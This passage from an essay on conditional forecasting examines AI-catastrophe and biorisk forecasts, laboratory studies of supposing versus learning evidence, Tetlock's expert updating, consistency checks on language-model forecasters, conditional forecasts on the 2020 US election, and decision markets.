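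The forecasts came from different groups, so comparing them cannot show that any particular person failed to update. The superforecasters in the later group may have lowered its median, although the generalists in the earlier study had agreed with the experts fairly closely. Some participants may not have heard about the virology result, but few of the biosecurity experts are likely to have missed it. AI companies had also been strengthening their safeguards. The earlier experts estimated that strong safeguards and compulsory screening of DNA orders would together cancel most of the added risk, but when the study came out no law required DNA companies to screen orders.

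The trial's result doesn't explain why the forecasts didn't rise, because the later forecasters gave their 0.3% before they knew it. The trial showed that an AI could match virologists on a test without helping novices much, but these forecasters had expected AI to more than double the novices' success rate. They still gave the same risk as people who had answered before the virology result, so they seem to have doubted that more capable novices would mean many more epidemics.

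The forecast based on a test score did not hold up, but forecasts that supposed a direct change in what people could do fared better. The earlier experts put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. Months later, a second group of forecasters put it at 1.3% if half of the novices with AI completed the core tasks in a trial. The two conditions are not identical, but most of the later forecasters thought that success in the trial's tasks was closely related to the ability to make influenza virus.

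A written test score is an attractive trigger for an agreement that takes effect when AI becomes dangerous, because developers can measure it cheaply. But the experts who forecast that a score would multiply the risk by five do not seem to have predicted how they or their colleagues would react when AI reached it. A trigger based on what people can do with AI would be slower and more expensive to check, but forecasts based on it would be more informative.

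A cleaner test of these forecasts would use the same people and the same outcome throughout. Before a trial reported, each forecaster would estimate the outcome under each possible result. They would then learn the actual result and answer again before seeing anyone else's estimate. Experiments on supposing and learning do something like this with simpler questions. AI forecasters may make such a test easier for catastrophic risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* has a set of leading AI models forecast biological and other risks every week, including how the risks would change if AI advanced faster or slower than expected. Models can answer hundreds of versions of a question, and a weekly record would show how far each forecast moved after news. But the record would be hard to interpret if the institute replaced its models with newer ones between the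 two answers, because that would again compare the stated views of one forecaster with the later views of another.

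## Experiments on whether conditional probabilities are consistent

A forecaster who puts the risk of catastrophe at 5% if there is a treaty should still say 5% when two governments sign one, if nothing else relevant has happened. The 5% should also be consistent with the forecaster's other probabilities. Psychologists and economists have tested both requirements, mostly with cards, coloured balls and past elections, where researchers can check the answers.

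### Supposing a result and learning it

Zhao, Crupi and colleagues (2012), in *Updating*, asked Princeton undergraduates about the 1992 presidential election, which most of them were too young to remember. Each question concerned two swing states. Twenty students watched the experimenter look up on a website whether Bill Clinton had won or lost one state, then estimated the chance that he had the same result in the other. Another twenty made the same estimate after supposing that he had won (or lost) the first state, without finding out whether he had. A control group of twenty heard nothing about a first state.

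| | Learned the first result | Supposed it | Told nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability for the second state | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Brier score | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.29 |

The students who supposed the first result were no more accurate than a person who always says 50%, who would get a Brier score of exactly 0.25. Their average was two points above the control group's, a difference that could easily be due to chance, whereas learning the same fact moved students by 13 points.

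The learners probably had some luck. Clinton won 11 of the 20 states on the researchers' list, so two states picked at random would have gone the same way only 48% of the time, but 60% of the pairs in the experiment did. This improved the scores of anyone who raised their estimate. Still, the learners could distinguish pairs that matched from pairs that didn't, giving them average estimates of 0.72 and 0.50, while the supposers gave 0.55 and 0.48. If only 48% of the pairs had matched, the learners' score would have been about 0.20, which is still better than 0.25.

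Each learner also answered five questions and had seen five real results by the last one, while the supposers had seen none. Some of the learners' advantage may come from that extra information. Two experiments with cards avoid this problem. Students saw 20 cards for half a second each, each with an animal and a coloured square, and then drew a card without seeing its face. One deck held nine green dogs, two green ducks, one yellow dog and eight yellow ducks, so a green card had a 9 in 11 (82%) chance of showing a dog. Students who saw half of the card were off by an average of 9 percentage points in one experiment and 13 in the other, while those who only supposed what it showed were off by 16 and 21.

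The card experiments cast some doubt on the idea that supposing always moves people too little. In one of the two, the supposers were less accurate than the learners, but their answers were further from 50%.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that participants asked to suppose something was true could not simulate what they would believe if it were. They ask the reader to imagine hearing that lions are roaming the neighbourhood and to say what else would then seem likely. For most forecasters, imagining what they would believe under a treaty in which the United States and China limit each other's training runs is more like the lions example than the result in Ohio.

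### A ball seen and a ball imagined

In *Contingent Belief Updating*, Aina, Amelio and Brütt (2024) used a task in which a computer picks bag A or bag B with equal probability and draws a ball from it. The participant knows how many blue and orange balls each bag holds, and estimates the probability that the ball came from A. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, gives the exact answer. If 30% of the balls in A and 95% of those in B are blue, the probability of A is 24% after a blue ball and 93% after an orange one.

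The 450 participants each did ten rounds, in one of three groups of 150. The first group saw the ball before answering. The second answered before seeing it, giving one answer in case it was blue and another in case it was orange, both on the same screen. The third also answered before seeing it, but for only one colour, which the computer chose at random.

| | Average error | Both colours moved the answer the same way |
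|---|---|---|
| Saw the ball | 7.2 points | 6% |
| Imagined both colours | 9.6 points | 8% |
| Imagined one colour | 11.2 points | 14% |

Imagining both colours raised the error by a third, and imagining one raised it by more than half. The last column shows how often people outright violated the coherence identity, which implies that blue and orange cannot both raise the chance of bag A above its starting value of 50%.

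People also updated too little. Aina and colleagues estimated the power to which participants had, in effect, raised the correct odds, where 1 is correct and a lower value means too small an update. The estimate was 0.76 for people who saw the ball, 0.70 for those who imagined both colours and 0.63 for those who imagined one, though the difference between 0.76 and 0.70 could be due to chance. At these values, a ball that should move someone from 50% to 85% would move them to about 79%, 77% and 75% respectively.

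The result depended on whether the bags were symmetric, meaning that blue was as common in A as orange was in B. In symmetric rounds, people who imagined both colours did about as well as people who saw the ball, apparently because comparing the two cases made up for the difficulty of imagining them. In asymmetric rounds, the comparison didn't help. Some participants treated asymmetric bags as symmetric and gave mirror-image answers, and this mistake hurt their performance more when the bags were more asymmetric.

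In the bag experiments, the rarer colour is always the stronger evidence, and the same applies to a treaty with a 5% chance. If a forecaster puts the risk with a treaty three points below the overall risk, the risk without one can be only 0.16 points above it, because the two branches must average to the overall risk when weighted by their probabilities. A forecaster who lowers the risk by three points for a treaty and raises it by three for no treaty makes the same mistake as the participants who gave mirror-image answers. Asking for both branches side by side, as Metaculus does with its conditional pairs, is therefore a weaker safeguard here than the symmetric rounds suggest. The conditional trees of McCaslin and colleagues asked for one branch and calculated the other, which preserves the identity but puts forecasters in the position of the group with the largest errors.

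Few specialists predicted these results. Before collecting the data, the researchers asked 38 academic economists whether imagining both colours would make people's beliefs more or less accurate than seeing the ball. No significant difference was expected by 61%, while 37% expected higher accuracy and one economist expected lower accuracy.

### Reputational bets

None of the students or online participants had a reputation to protect. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost 20 years collecting forecasts from political experts who did. His book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) checks whether they changed their minds as their own statements, which he calls reputational bets, required.

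An expert first says how confident they are in their view of some situation, and then how likely an event is if that view is right and if it is wrong. Together, these three numbers fix how confident the expert should be once the outcome is known. Take an invented expert who is 80% sure of a theory, and who gives an event a 20% chance if the theory is right and 60% if it is wrong. If the event happens, Bayes' theorem gives

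0.8 × 0.2 / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.6) ≈ 57%,

so the expert owes a fall of 23 points.

When events surprised them, Tetlock's experts updated their beliefs by only part of the required amount. He ranked them on a scale from "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea everywhere, to "foxes", who draw on many ideas and distrust grand theories. According to Collins, foxes in Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* moved about 59% of the required amount and hedgehogs 19%. In the invented example, the fox would end up at about 66% and the hedgehog at about 76%. Some hedgehogs grew more confident after being wrong.

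Hedgehogs were much more willing to adjust their confidence when events went their way. *Expert Political Judgment* reports that in those cases hedgehogs moved by 80% of the required amount and foxes by 60%. The invented expert's confidence should rise by 9 points if the event does not happen, which the expert considers 72% likely, and fall by 23 points if it does, which has a 28% chance. For someone who follows Bayes' theorem, the expected gain and loss cancel out. They also cancel out for a fox, who shrinks both moves by the same proportion. A hedgehog gains about 7 points or loses about 4, and so can expect to become roughly 4 points more confident from a test that should, on average, leave their confidence unchanged.

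LeCompte lists seven explanations from the book that experts gave for failed forecasts, including that the test was flawed, that the forecast nearly came true, and that it was right but early. Tetlock also examines such defences in *Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics*, a chapter on conditional forecasts. An expert who makes a conditional forecast can also always say that the condition was never truly met. Experts remembered their old forecasts as more accurate than they were, so without a written record they may not notice that a forecast failed.

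### Why both findings can hold

In the laboratory, people changed their probabilities more when they learned that something had happened than when they only supposed it had. In Tetlock's study, experts changed theirs less after an event than their earlier answers implied they should. These results are compatible because Tetlock calculated the implied change from the experts' other answers, using Bayes' theorem. If he had asked them directly how confident they would be if the event happened, they might well have named a smaller change.

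In the experiment with the bags, the correct calculation changes a belief most, seeing the ball changes it less, and imagining the ball changes it least. Consistent with this order, Tetlock found that seeing evidence changes beliefs less than the correct calculation does, and Zhao and colleagues found that imagining evidence changes them less than seeing it.

Reputation probably widens the gap for experts, because a wrong forecast in their field can hurt their careers more than a wrong guess about a bag of balls. Some of the experts' excuses may also have been sound. Real events arrive with other news, and a forecaster who learns more than the bare fact of the event need not update by exactly the promised amount. However, experts often claimed a near miss for themselves, while Collins notes that almost none did so for rivals whose predictions had failed, which counts against this defence.

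Given the laboratory result, forecasters who are simply asked for the risk if a treaty exists are likely to give an answer too close to the overall risk. If a panel estimates the risk at 10% without a treaty and 9% with one, its members may think treaties do little, or they may have failed to picture a world with one. Multiplying the gap by a correction factor would be a mistake, because the size of this bias varied between experiments and nobody has measured it for AI. It would also magnify any selection effect in the gap.

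The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration said that a real demonstration of dangerous abilities would shift their views. Judging by the experts in Tetlock's book, they will probably shift some of the way and find reasons not to go further, as the Active Site forecasters may have done. People who forecast that a treaty would make the world much safer are likely to do the same if one is signed and the danger signs continue. They could say that the treaty was too weak to count, and if their forecast was about 2050, they could blame bad timing for decades.

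A forecaster can check for this problem in advance by estimating the same number in two ways. Suppose the forecaster puts the overall risk of catastrophe at 10%, the chance of a treaty at 5%, and the risk with a treaty at 9%. By Bayes' theorem, this implies that a treaty exists in 4.5% of the worlds that end in catastrophe, only slightly less than the share in the other worlds. A forecaster who thinks the share is nearer 2% should have put the risk with a treaty at 4%. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) proposes a version of this check for groups, in which rival schools of thought negotiate their bets beforehand and keep scorecards that reward people for honouring them.

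### Whether people's numbers add up

Tetlock also found that experts' probabilities become inconsistent when a question is broken into pieces. Around the time of Quebec's referendum on separation, he asked some of them whether Canada would break up. Their probabilities for the simple question added up to 1. When he split the question into detailed scenarios, with different election results, referendum results and levels of acrimony, the average total rose to 1.58. The foxes, who were otherwise the better forecasters, reached 2.09. When the foxes had to adjust their numbers to add up to 1, they did not return to their first answers, and their accuracy fell to the level of the hedgehogs.

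According to LeCompte, imagining a scenario makes it seem more likely, especially if it is detailed and involves change. An AI treaty would be a change, and the 2023 workshop had a detailed story, involving terrorists and blackmail, of how one might come about. A forecaster who has just worked through such a story may overestimate the chance of a treaty. They may also underestimate how different the world would be with one, because they have only supposed that it exists.

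Some of these errors may be noise. Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, propose that people follow probability theory by counting remembered examples, but sometimes misread an example as they count. If the true probability is *p* and they misread a fraction *d* of the examples, their average answer is (1 − 2*d*)*p* + *d*. This pulls small probabilities up and large ones down.

Nobody has memories of an AI treaty, so we can apply the idea to imagined futures. Suppose a forecaster imagines many futures and classifies each one twice, by whether it has a treaty and by whether it ends in catastrophe, with a 5% error rate each time.

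| | Correct | Reported on average |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a treaty | 5% | 9.5% |
| Risk with a treaty | 2% | 10.4% |
| Risk without a treaty | 10% | 14.0% |
| Overall risk | 9.6% | 13.6% |

The risk with a treaty is one-fifth of the risk without one, but noise in the forecaster's judgments makes it seem about three-quarters as high. This happens because treaties are rare. The forecaster wrongly classifies 5% of the futures without a treaty as having one, and these errors are as numerous as the correctly classified treaties, so half of the futures in the "treaty" group don't have one. If the forecaster knew for certain that a treaty existed, their average risk estimate would be 6.8%. Noise alone can therefore make supposing that a treaty exists change the forecaster's estimate less than learning that one does.

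The reported numbers in the table also pass the coherence test perfectly. Every future classified as a catastrophe is sorted into either the treaty branch or the no-treaty branch, so the weighted average of the two branches always equals the reported overall risk, however bad the sorting is. *A model of conditional probability judgment* (Costello and Watts, 2016) predicts this kind of split, with people's conditional probabilities agreeing closely with probability theory in expressions where the noise cancels and departing from it elsewhere. An experiment strongly confirmed the prediction.

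A better test for the treaty forecaster uses an expression in which the noise does not cancel. If asked directly for the probability of both a treaty and a catastrophe, the same noisy forecaster would say about 5%, whereas multiplying their estimates of 9.5% and 10.4% gives 1%. Researchers who want to know how far to trust a survey's conditional forecasts should therefore also ask for the probability of both events.

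Inconsistency can also help decide whose forecasts to trust. *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2011) combined nearly half a million probability estimates that about 16,000 people had made about the 2008 US presidential election. The method looks for a coherent set of probabilities as close as possible to everyone's estimates, and gives more weight to people who seem credible, judged partly by how consistent their own estimates are. The weighted forecasts were significantly more accurate than the unweighted ones. This is encouraging for questions about AI catastrophe, where nobody has a track record to base weights on. But many of those people could partly foresee the outcome of the 2008 election, and weighting cannot add knowledge that nobody in the group has.

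### Language models as forecasters

Consistency is easy to test in AI forecasters. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) applies ten checks to forecasters built from models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A forecaster fails a check if its answers are at least as inconsistent as giving the two main parties a combined 110% chance of winning a presidential election. One check tests whether the probability of an event equals the average of its probabilities if a second event does and does not happen, weighted by how likely each case is. OpenAI's o1-mini failed this check 47% of the time on questions from forecasting sites. Another tests whether the probability that two events both happen equals the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first. o1-mini failed that check 41% of the time on the same kind of questions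 and 66% of the time on questions written from news articles.

The product check also best identified accurate forecasters. Across the models, failing it had a correlation of 0.92 with poor Brier scores on the questions from forecasting sites and 0.71 on the news questions. For the branch identity, the correlations were 0.20 and −0.11, although a second way of measuring violations gave 0.77 on the first set. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster who says 50% to everything satisfies the branch identity. The comparison covers only a few models, and better models tend to be both more accurate and more consistent. Even so, the result is what one would expect from the noise example.

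Language models also under-react to evidence. In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) tested models in roughly the way Tetlock tested experts. They compared how much a model changed its probabilities after seeing a piece of evidence with how much it should have changed them, given how likely the model itself rated that evidence under each answer. Every model moved too little. The listed figures range from 30% to 48% of the required change in log odds, and larger models generally came closer. The models had at most about 15 billion parameters and no training beyond text prediction, so they are very different from the systems people now use for forecasting.

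*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) finds the same weakness in models that act on their beliefs. The models ran a series of experiments and revised their probabilities after each one. Within a few experiments their beliefs were far from the correct ones, which cut their final success rates by at least 30% compared with an ideal reasoner. Letting the models reason before answering closed much of the gap, and one of them, Gemma-4-31B, stayed mostly consistent for up to ten experiments.

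Forecasts from several models can also be inconsistent with each other even when each model is consistent on its own, and the same is true of panels of people. In *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (2026), different models each estimate the probability of one of three mutually exclusive outcomes. The three probabilities should add up to 1, but they add up to 1.34 for the party of New York's next governor and 0.71 for the World Health Organization's emergency declarations in 2026. The 2023 workshop's mismatched forecasts of the number of leading developers may be another example.

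Making forecasts consistent doesn't always make them more accurate. Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's answers to satisfy one consistency check and found no reliable gain in accuracy or on the other checks. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, had more success with a GPT-5.1 forecaster that could search the news. They trained a second model to read the forecaster's written reasoning on a cluster of related questions and reconcile the answers. This improved the Brier score by 9.3% and removed 82% to 90% of the measured inconsistency. When the second model saw only the probabilities, the score improved by 2.7%. Moving the answers to the nearest consistent set made them perfectly consistent and improved the score by 2.8%.

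So most of the gain came from going back to the reasons for each forecast, which supports treating a person's incoherent first answers as a draft. The method handles opposites, sets of exclusive outcomes, and events that imply one another. It does not yet cover conditional probabilities, so a forecaster it has made consistent could still contradict its other answers when estimating risk under a treaty.

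## Conditional forecasts on the 2020 US election

An election lets researchers compare conditional forecasts with what happened, whereas consistency checks only compare a forecaster's numbers with one another. In 2020 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy paid Hypermind, a forecasting company, to collect forecasts of how the United States would fare if Donald Trump won the November election and if he did not. The contest, called the Long Fork Project, offered $20,000 in prizes, according to *Forecasting Newsletter September 2020* (2020).

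Between August and November 2020, participants forecast US Covid deaths, GDP, the S&P 500 share index, the share of people of prime working age with jobs, and the country's rank in the World Happiness Report. They forecast each for the end of 2022 and the end of 2024, once assuming Trump would win and once assuming he would not. Because Joe Biden won, only the forecasts that assumed Trump would not win could be scored.

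### How the 2022 forecasts scored

Javier Prieto, who worked at Open Philanthropy, scored the first half of the contest in *Some Thoughts on Conditional Forecasts* (2023). He applied two measures to the group's combined forecast on the last day of the contest. The log score compares the probability the forecast gave to the true value with the probability under a uniform guess across the permitted values. A score of zero means the two are equal, and each extra point doubles the probability the forecast gave to the true value. The second measure is the share of the forecast's probability at or below the true value. A figure near 50% means the true value fell near the middle of the forecast.

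| Figure for 2022 | Log score | Probability at or below the true value | Forecast and result |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | 2.9 | 42% | Close |
| GDP | 1.4 | 93% | Higher than expected |
| Happiness rank | −1.1 | 5% | 17th to 20th expected, 15th in fact |
| Employment | −2.4 | 99.5% | 4 percentage points higher than expected |
| Covid deaths | Minus infinity | 100% | 100,000 to 300,000 expected, 750,000 in fact |

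Two of the five forecasts beat chance. The S&P 500 forecast gave the true value about seven times the probability that a uniform guess would have. Beating a uniform guess is a low bar, because it depends on how wide a range the organisers permit. Prieto guesses that GDP and share prices were easier because forecasters could extend a trend or copy the prices of financial contracts. But he could not find a mid-2020 price for the relevant S&P contract, and he suspects hardly anyone trades such contracts until about 18 months before they expire.

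The Covid forecast scored minus infinity because it gave the true value zero probability. Prieto doesn't say which months the 750,000 deaths cover. The total American toll had passed a million by the end of 2022, so the figure presumably leaves out 2020. Metaculus forecasters made much the same mistake, largely missing the waves of the following two winters.

An exact zero may be partly due to how Hypermind combined the answers. In *Surprisingly-Popular Forecasting of Range Variables*, Servan-Schreiber and Balick (2021) describe a method that divides the range into narrow bands and ignores any probability below 5% that a forecaster gives to a band. Under that method, a value that everyone thought unlikely could end up with a combined probability of zero. They do not say whether the election contest used this method.

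### The gap between two presidents

The choice of president hardly changed most of the forecasts. Prieto measures the gap between the forecasts under each president as a share of the range of permitted answers. *Some Thoughts on Conditional Forecasts* reports ten gaps, for five figures at two dates, and six were under 5%. The gaps for GDP and employment were all under 1%. The largest were for Covid deaths, at 9% for 2022 and 14% for 2024.

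Where the forecasts for the two election outcomes differed, the error was larger than the difference. The average forecast for the US's place in the happiness ranking was 19.9 if Trump won and 18.4 if he lost, a gap of 1.5 places. The US came 15th, so the forecast for a Trump loss was off by 3.4 places, about twice the gap. The forecast for Covid deaths was too low by roughly half a million, about 13 times the gap, which implies that forecasters expected the choice of president to change the toll by something like 40,000.

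Prieto gives no such ratio for GDP or employment. If the forecasts were roughly bell-shaped, his scores imply that the errors for both were at least 20 times the gap.

The S&P 500 is harder to judge because the published table seems to contain a mistake. It lists a 2022 gap of 7.5% of the range for the S&P and 1.6% for the happiness ranking. The happiness gap of 1.5 places would be 1.6% of the range only if the question allowed more than 90 ranks, which is hard to reconcile with the ranking's poor log score. Prieto also describes the happiness forecasts as meaningfully different and the three economic ones as roughly the same, so the table probably swaps the two rows. If so, the S&P gap was 1.6% of the range and the error about 1%, and the S&P would be the only one of the five figures where the gap was larger than the error, though only slightly.

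Prieto concludes from these results that readers should be less inclined to believe a difference between two branches when it is smaller than the error expected from the method's record. The comparison should use the forecaster's usual error on similar questions, because a single result can be lucky. The S&P forecast landed within 1% of the range, but its probabilities were spread widely enough that a miss of 4% or 5% would have been unsurprising.

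For yes-or-no questions, the usual error has to be estimated from calibration over many questions, because a single forecast of 60% is off by either 40 or 60 points whatever happens. Where no such record exists, the inconsistency between a group's own forecasts is a rough substitute. At the 2023 AI policy workshop, two forecasts of the number of leading AI developers conflicted by more than 25 points, so the 17-point gap between the branches with and without compute restrictions is weak evidence that restrictions would increase the number.

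### Errors that both branches share

The rule can be too harsh. A new variant of the virus would have killed many people under either president, so a forecaster who failed to foresee it would have been too low on both branches, and the gap between them could still have been right. Suppose the typical error on each branch is *s* and the correlation between the two errors is *r*. The typical error in the gap is then

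*s* × √(2(1 − *r*)).

If the errors in the two forecasts are unrelated, the gap between the forecasts has an error of 1.4*s*, which makes it less reliable than either forecast. At a correlation of 0.5 the error is *s*, as Prieto's rule assumes, and at 0.9 it is 0.45*s*. The 1.5-place gap in the happiness ranking would exceed its likely error if the correlation were above about 0.9, which is possible. The Covid gap would exceed its likely error only if the correlation were above 0.997.

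Shared errors also cancel only if they add the same amount to both branches. Suppose a Trump victory would have raised Covid deaths by a fifth, and forecasters knew this. If they expected 200,000 deaths without him, they would have predicted a difference of 40,000. If the actual number without him was 750,000, the true difference would have been 150,000. The forecasters would have had the right ratio, but their predicted difference would have been far too small. Ratios may therefore be better to compare in forecasts of AI catastrophe, where people's estimates of the overall risk differ by factors of ten or more.

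The 2020 election can't show how much error two conditional forecasts share, because nobody knows what a Trump term beginning in 2021 would have brought. An experiment with two groups can measure this because both outcomes are observed. In the Active Site trial, virologists overestimated the novices' success by 23 points without AI and by 35 points with it, but their forecast of the gap between the groups was off by only 11 points because part of the error cancelled. The median forecast of all 77 forecasters was off by 5 points without AI, 22 points with it, and 16 points on the gap, about three times the error for the group without AI.

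### Whether the election was a fair test

Small gaps between the forecasts might mean that people cannot forecast conditionally. If forecasts barely change depending on whether Trump or someone else is president, it is hard to think of a condition that would change them more. Prieto takes this worry seriously but thinks the questions were a poor test. As he understands it, economic growth depends little on which party holds the White House, so a good forecaster should have given nearly the same answer in both cases.

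Prieto also considers an objection to his defence, which is that a forecaster who expected a slide into autocracy or a violent insurrection under one president should have given different answers to almost every question. He finds weak evidence that such fears were unwarranted at the time. Throughout 2020, Metaculus put the chance of a second American civil war before July 2021 at about 0.5%, and it peaked at about 3% around the attack on the Capitol on 6 January. He acknowledges that civil war is a much higher bar than insurrection.

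He also argues that conditional questions elsewhere do produce large gaps. When he wrote, Metaculus gave a 37% chance that the United States would restrict computing capacity before 2050 if AI reached roughly human level by 2040, and 22% if AI did not.

That example shows that forecasters can respond to a condition, but not that they respond correctly, since neither conditional forecast could be scored for many years. It also implies a selection effect in any forecast conditional on restrictions. If the overall probability of human-level AI by 2040 is 50%, the probability is 63% in worlds with restrictions and 45% in worlds without them.

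### Other forecasts on the same election

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) asked similar questions on Foretell, its public forecasting site. CSET's *Forecasting the Election's Effect on American Opinion of China* reports that the crowd expected 74% of Americans to have an unfavourable view of China in 2022 if Trump won and 68% if Biden did. Pew Research Center's *Some Americans' views of China turned more negative after 2020* puts the actual figure at 82%. Biden won, so the 68% forecast was the one that could be scored, and it was 14 points too low. That error is more than twice the 6-point difference between the two forecasts.

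Some of that error comes from a change in how Pew asked. CSET started from a figure of 73% and described a telephone survey, but Pew ran its 2022 survey on an online panel and now gives 79% for 2020. Comparing the changes is fairer. The crowd expected unfavourable views to fall by five points under Biden, but they rose by three, so the error was eight points, which still exceeds the gap of six.

Another Foretell question concerned O visas, which go to people of extraordinary ability and to their supporters and families. In *Forecasting the Election's Effect on "Extraordinary" Chinese Talent in the United States*, Page (2020) reports that the crowd expected Chinese nationals to receive 3.5% of these visas in 2021 if Trump won and 4.5% if Biden won. Page writes that the crowd expected the election to affect visa policy "significantly", and uses the result as an example of how such forecasts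 can inform policymakers about the effects of a decision.

Readers could have applied Prieto's rule to this forecast before the election. The crowd gave a 68% chance that the share would lie between 2.9% and 6.0% under Biden, and between 2.1% and 5.0% under Trump. Each range extends about one and a half points either side of its middle, while the Biden and Trump forecasts differed by one point. CSET's summary table gives the Biden figure as 5.5%, which is the share Page reports for 2019, so a policymaker who relied on that table could see a gap twice as large. Few people were forecasting, and *Forecasting Newsletter September 2020*, whose author was competing on Foretell, complained that participants updated so seldom that some combined forecasts were clearly out of date.

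### The record on forecasting platforms

The second half of the Hypermind contest came due at the end of 2024, but nobody seems to have published scores for it. Those scores would be useful because the only gap above 10% of the range, on Covid deaths, is in that half.

Hypermind's record on ordinary questions is good. Servan-Schreiber (2026), in *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi*, analyses 1,141 play-money markets and finds that prices differed from the actual frequencies by about one percentage point on average. The report does not cover conditional forecasts, and it counts trades over the whole life of each market, including the last days, when the answer may be nearly obvious. Using one point as the usual error for a forecast of a president's effect two years later would lead readers to trust the gap between the conditional forecasts far too much.

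Metaculus has the most material for a proper test. Its *Conditional Cup* (2023) ran from October 2023 to December 2024, and Metaculus posted a new conditional pair each week, with about 60 planned. There appears to be no public analysis of the accuracy of these forecasts or of the site's conditional pairs in general.

In Metaculus' conditional pair *Will Joe Biden Grant Clemency to Hunter?*, 12 forecasters gave a 10% chance of clemency if a Democrat won the 2024 election and 32% if not. Biden pardoned his son after Trump's victory, so Metaculus scored the 32% forecast and annulled the other branch. The Brier score was 0.46, worse than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would have scored. Other pairs take much longer to resolve. Metaculus' *US vs. OECD PISA Math Scores?* (2024) covers American pupils' results in 2029 if Trump won in 2024. It stopped taking forecasts once the election was settled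 and is due to resolve in November 2030.

An analyst could still learn something from the one branch that comes true. If assuming the condition gave forecasters real information, the forecast for that branch should usually be closer to the truth than an overall forecast made on the same day, which would lie between the two branches. Five of the forecasts described here allow this comparison. The condition improved the forecasts for the happiness ranking and Hunter Biden's pardon. It worsened the forecasts for Covid deaths and for opinion of China, where the Biden branch was the lower one and the truth was above both branches.

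The fifth question was whether the next administration would bring an antitrust case against Amazon, Facebook or Apple. Foretell's crowd gave a 67% chance if Trump won and 60% if Biden won. Federal agencies sued Amazon in 2023 and Apple in 2024, so here too, conditioning on Biden's win moved the forecast in the wrong direction.

Two successes in five is no better than chance, but five comparisons are too few to show that the conditions were useless. Errors common to both branches, such as the missed Covid waves, can also decide a comparison regardless of what the forecasters understood about presidents. Those errors would tend to average out over the 60 or so pairs in the Conditional Cup, which cover unrelated subjects.

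## Decision markets and the difference between predicting and causing

Hypermind and Metaculus asked people for conditional forecasts on the 2020 and 2024 elections. In a conditional market, people bet instead, and the price of the bet is the forecast. Some economists would use these prices to choose policy.

The blogger Dynomight explains the mechanism with the example of a treaty to cut carbon emissions. One person bets $9 that emissions will be higher in ten years, against another person's $1 that they will be lower. If the treaty becomes law, the winner takes the other's stake. If it doesn't, both get their money back. Because of the refund, neither has to estimate the treaty's chances, only how likely higher emissions are if it passes. If many people trade and the odds settle at nine to one, the market gives a 90% chance of higher emissions under the treaty. A second market, which refunds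 everyone if the treaty passes, gives the chance of higher emissions without it.

A decision market runs one such market for each option and uses the prices to guide the choice. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, traces the idea to an article he wrote in 1999. He calls the version for governments futarchy. Citizens would vote on what they want, expressed as some measure of national welfare. Traders would bet on that measure with and without each proposed policy, and the government would adopt each policy if the price was higher with it than without it.

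### A market that chose which experiments to repeat

The best test of a decision market comes from social science, where many published findings fail when someone repeats the experiment. For *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues took 41 online experiments published in a leading journal between 2015 and 2018. They gave each of 162 researchers $50 to trade on whether the findings would replicate, meaning a new, usually larger run would find a statistically significant effect in the same direction.

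The traders knew in advance that the team would repeat the 12 studies with the highest final prices, the 12 with the lowest, and two drawn at random from the other 17. The random draw gave them a reason to bet honestly on the middle studies, which otherwise could never pay out. Each middle study had a 2-in-17 chance of selection, so the team multiplied its payoffs by 8.5, the inverse of that chance.

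| Studies | Average final price | Replicated |
|---|---|---|
| 12 highest-priced | 86.6% | 10 (83%) |
| 12 lowest-priced | 29.6% | 4 (33%) |
| 2 drawn at random | About 63% | 0 |

The prices separated strong findings from weak ones, and the average prices for the two larger groups were close to the results. But even these groups are small, so the replication rate could plausibly be anywhere from 52% to 98% for the highest-priced studies and from 10% to 65% for the lowest-priced. Holzmeister and colleagues call the evidence for a difference between them only "suggestive".

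The market's forecasts were only slightly more accurate than the traders' earlier survey answers. The average survey answers had a Brier score of 0.202, against 0.188 for the market, and the two sets of forecasts had a 0.9 correlation. Holzmeister and colleagues conclude that a simple, cheaper poll could be a good substitute. Someone who wants forecasts about a treaty might therefore lose little by asking people instead of having them bet.

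The setting also suited a market unusually well. The team had its answers in about two years. Only prices and a random draw determined which studies were repeated, so the selection of a study could not reveal something the organisers knew and the traders didn't. Repeating an experiment doesn't affect whether its finding is true, whereas a government adopts a policy to change the outcome that traders are predicting. Traders also only had to estimate what would happen if the team repeated a study, not what would happen if it didn't.

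### Seven worlds and two candidates

The difference between P(D | C) and P(D | do C) matters again when we compare two branches. Anders Huitfeldt (2015), in *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, shows how this difference can make a market misleading even when every trader is rational and fully informed.

In his example, Hillary Clinton faces Jeb Bush in the 2016 US election, and voters fear a nuclear attack by North Korea's leader, Kim Jong-un. They set up a market to find out whether the choice of president affects the danger. Everyone knows that the world is in one of seven equally likely states, and that in each state the choice of president has no effect on whether the attack happens.

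| State | Kim stays in power | Winner if nobody intervenes | Nuclear attack under either president |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Clinton | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | Clinton | No |
| 3 | Yes | Bush | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | Bush | No |
| 5 | No | Clinton | No |
| 6 | No | Bush | No |
| 7 | No | Bush | No |

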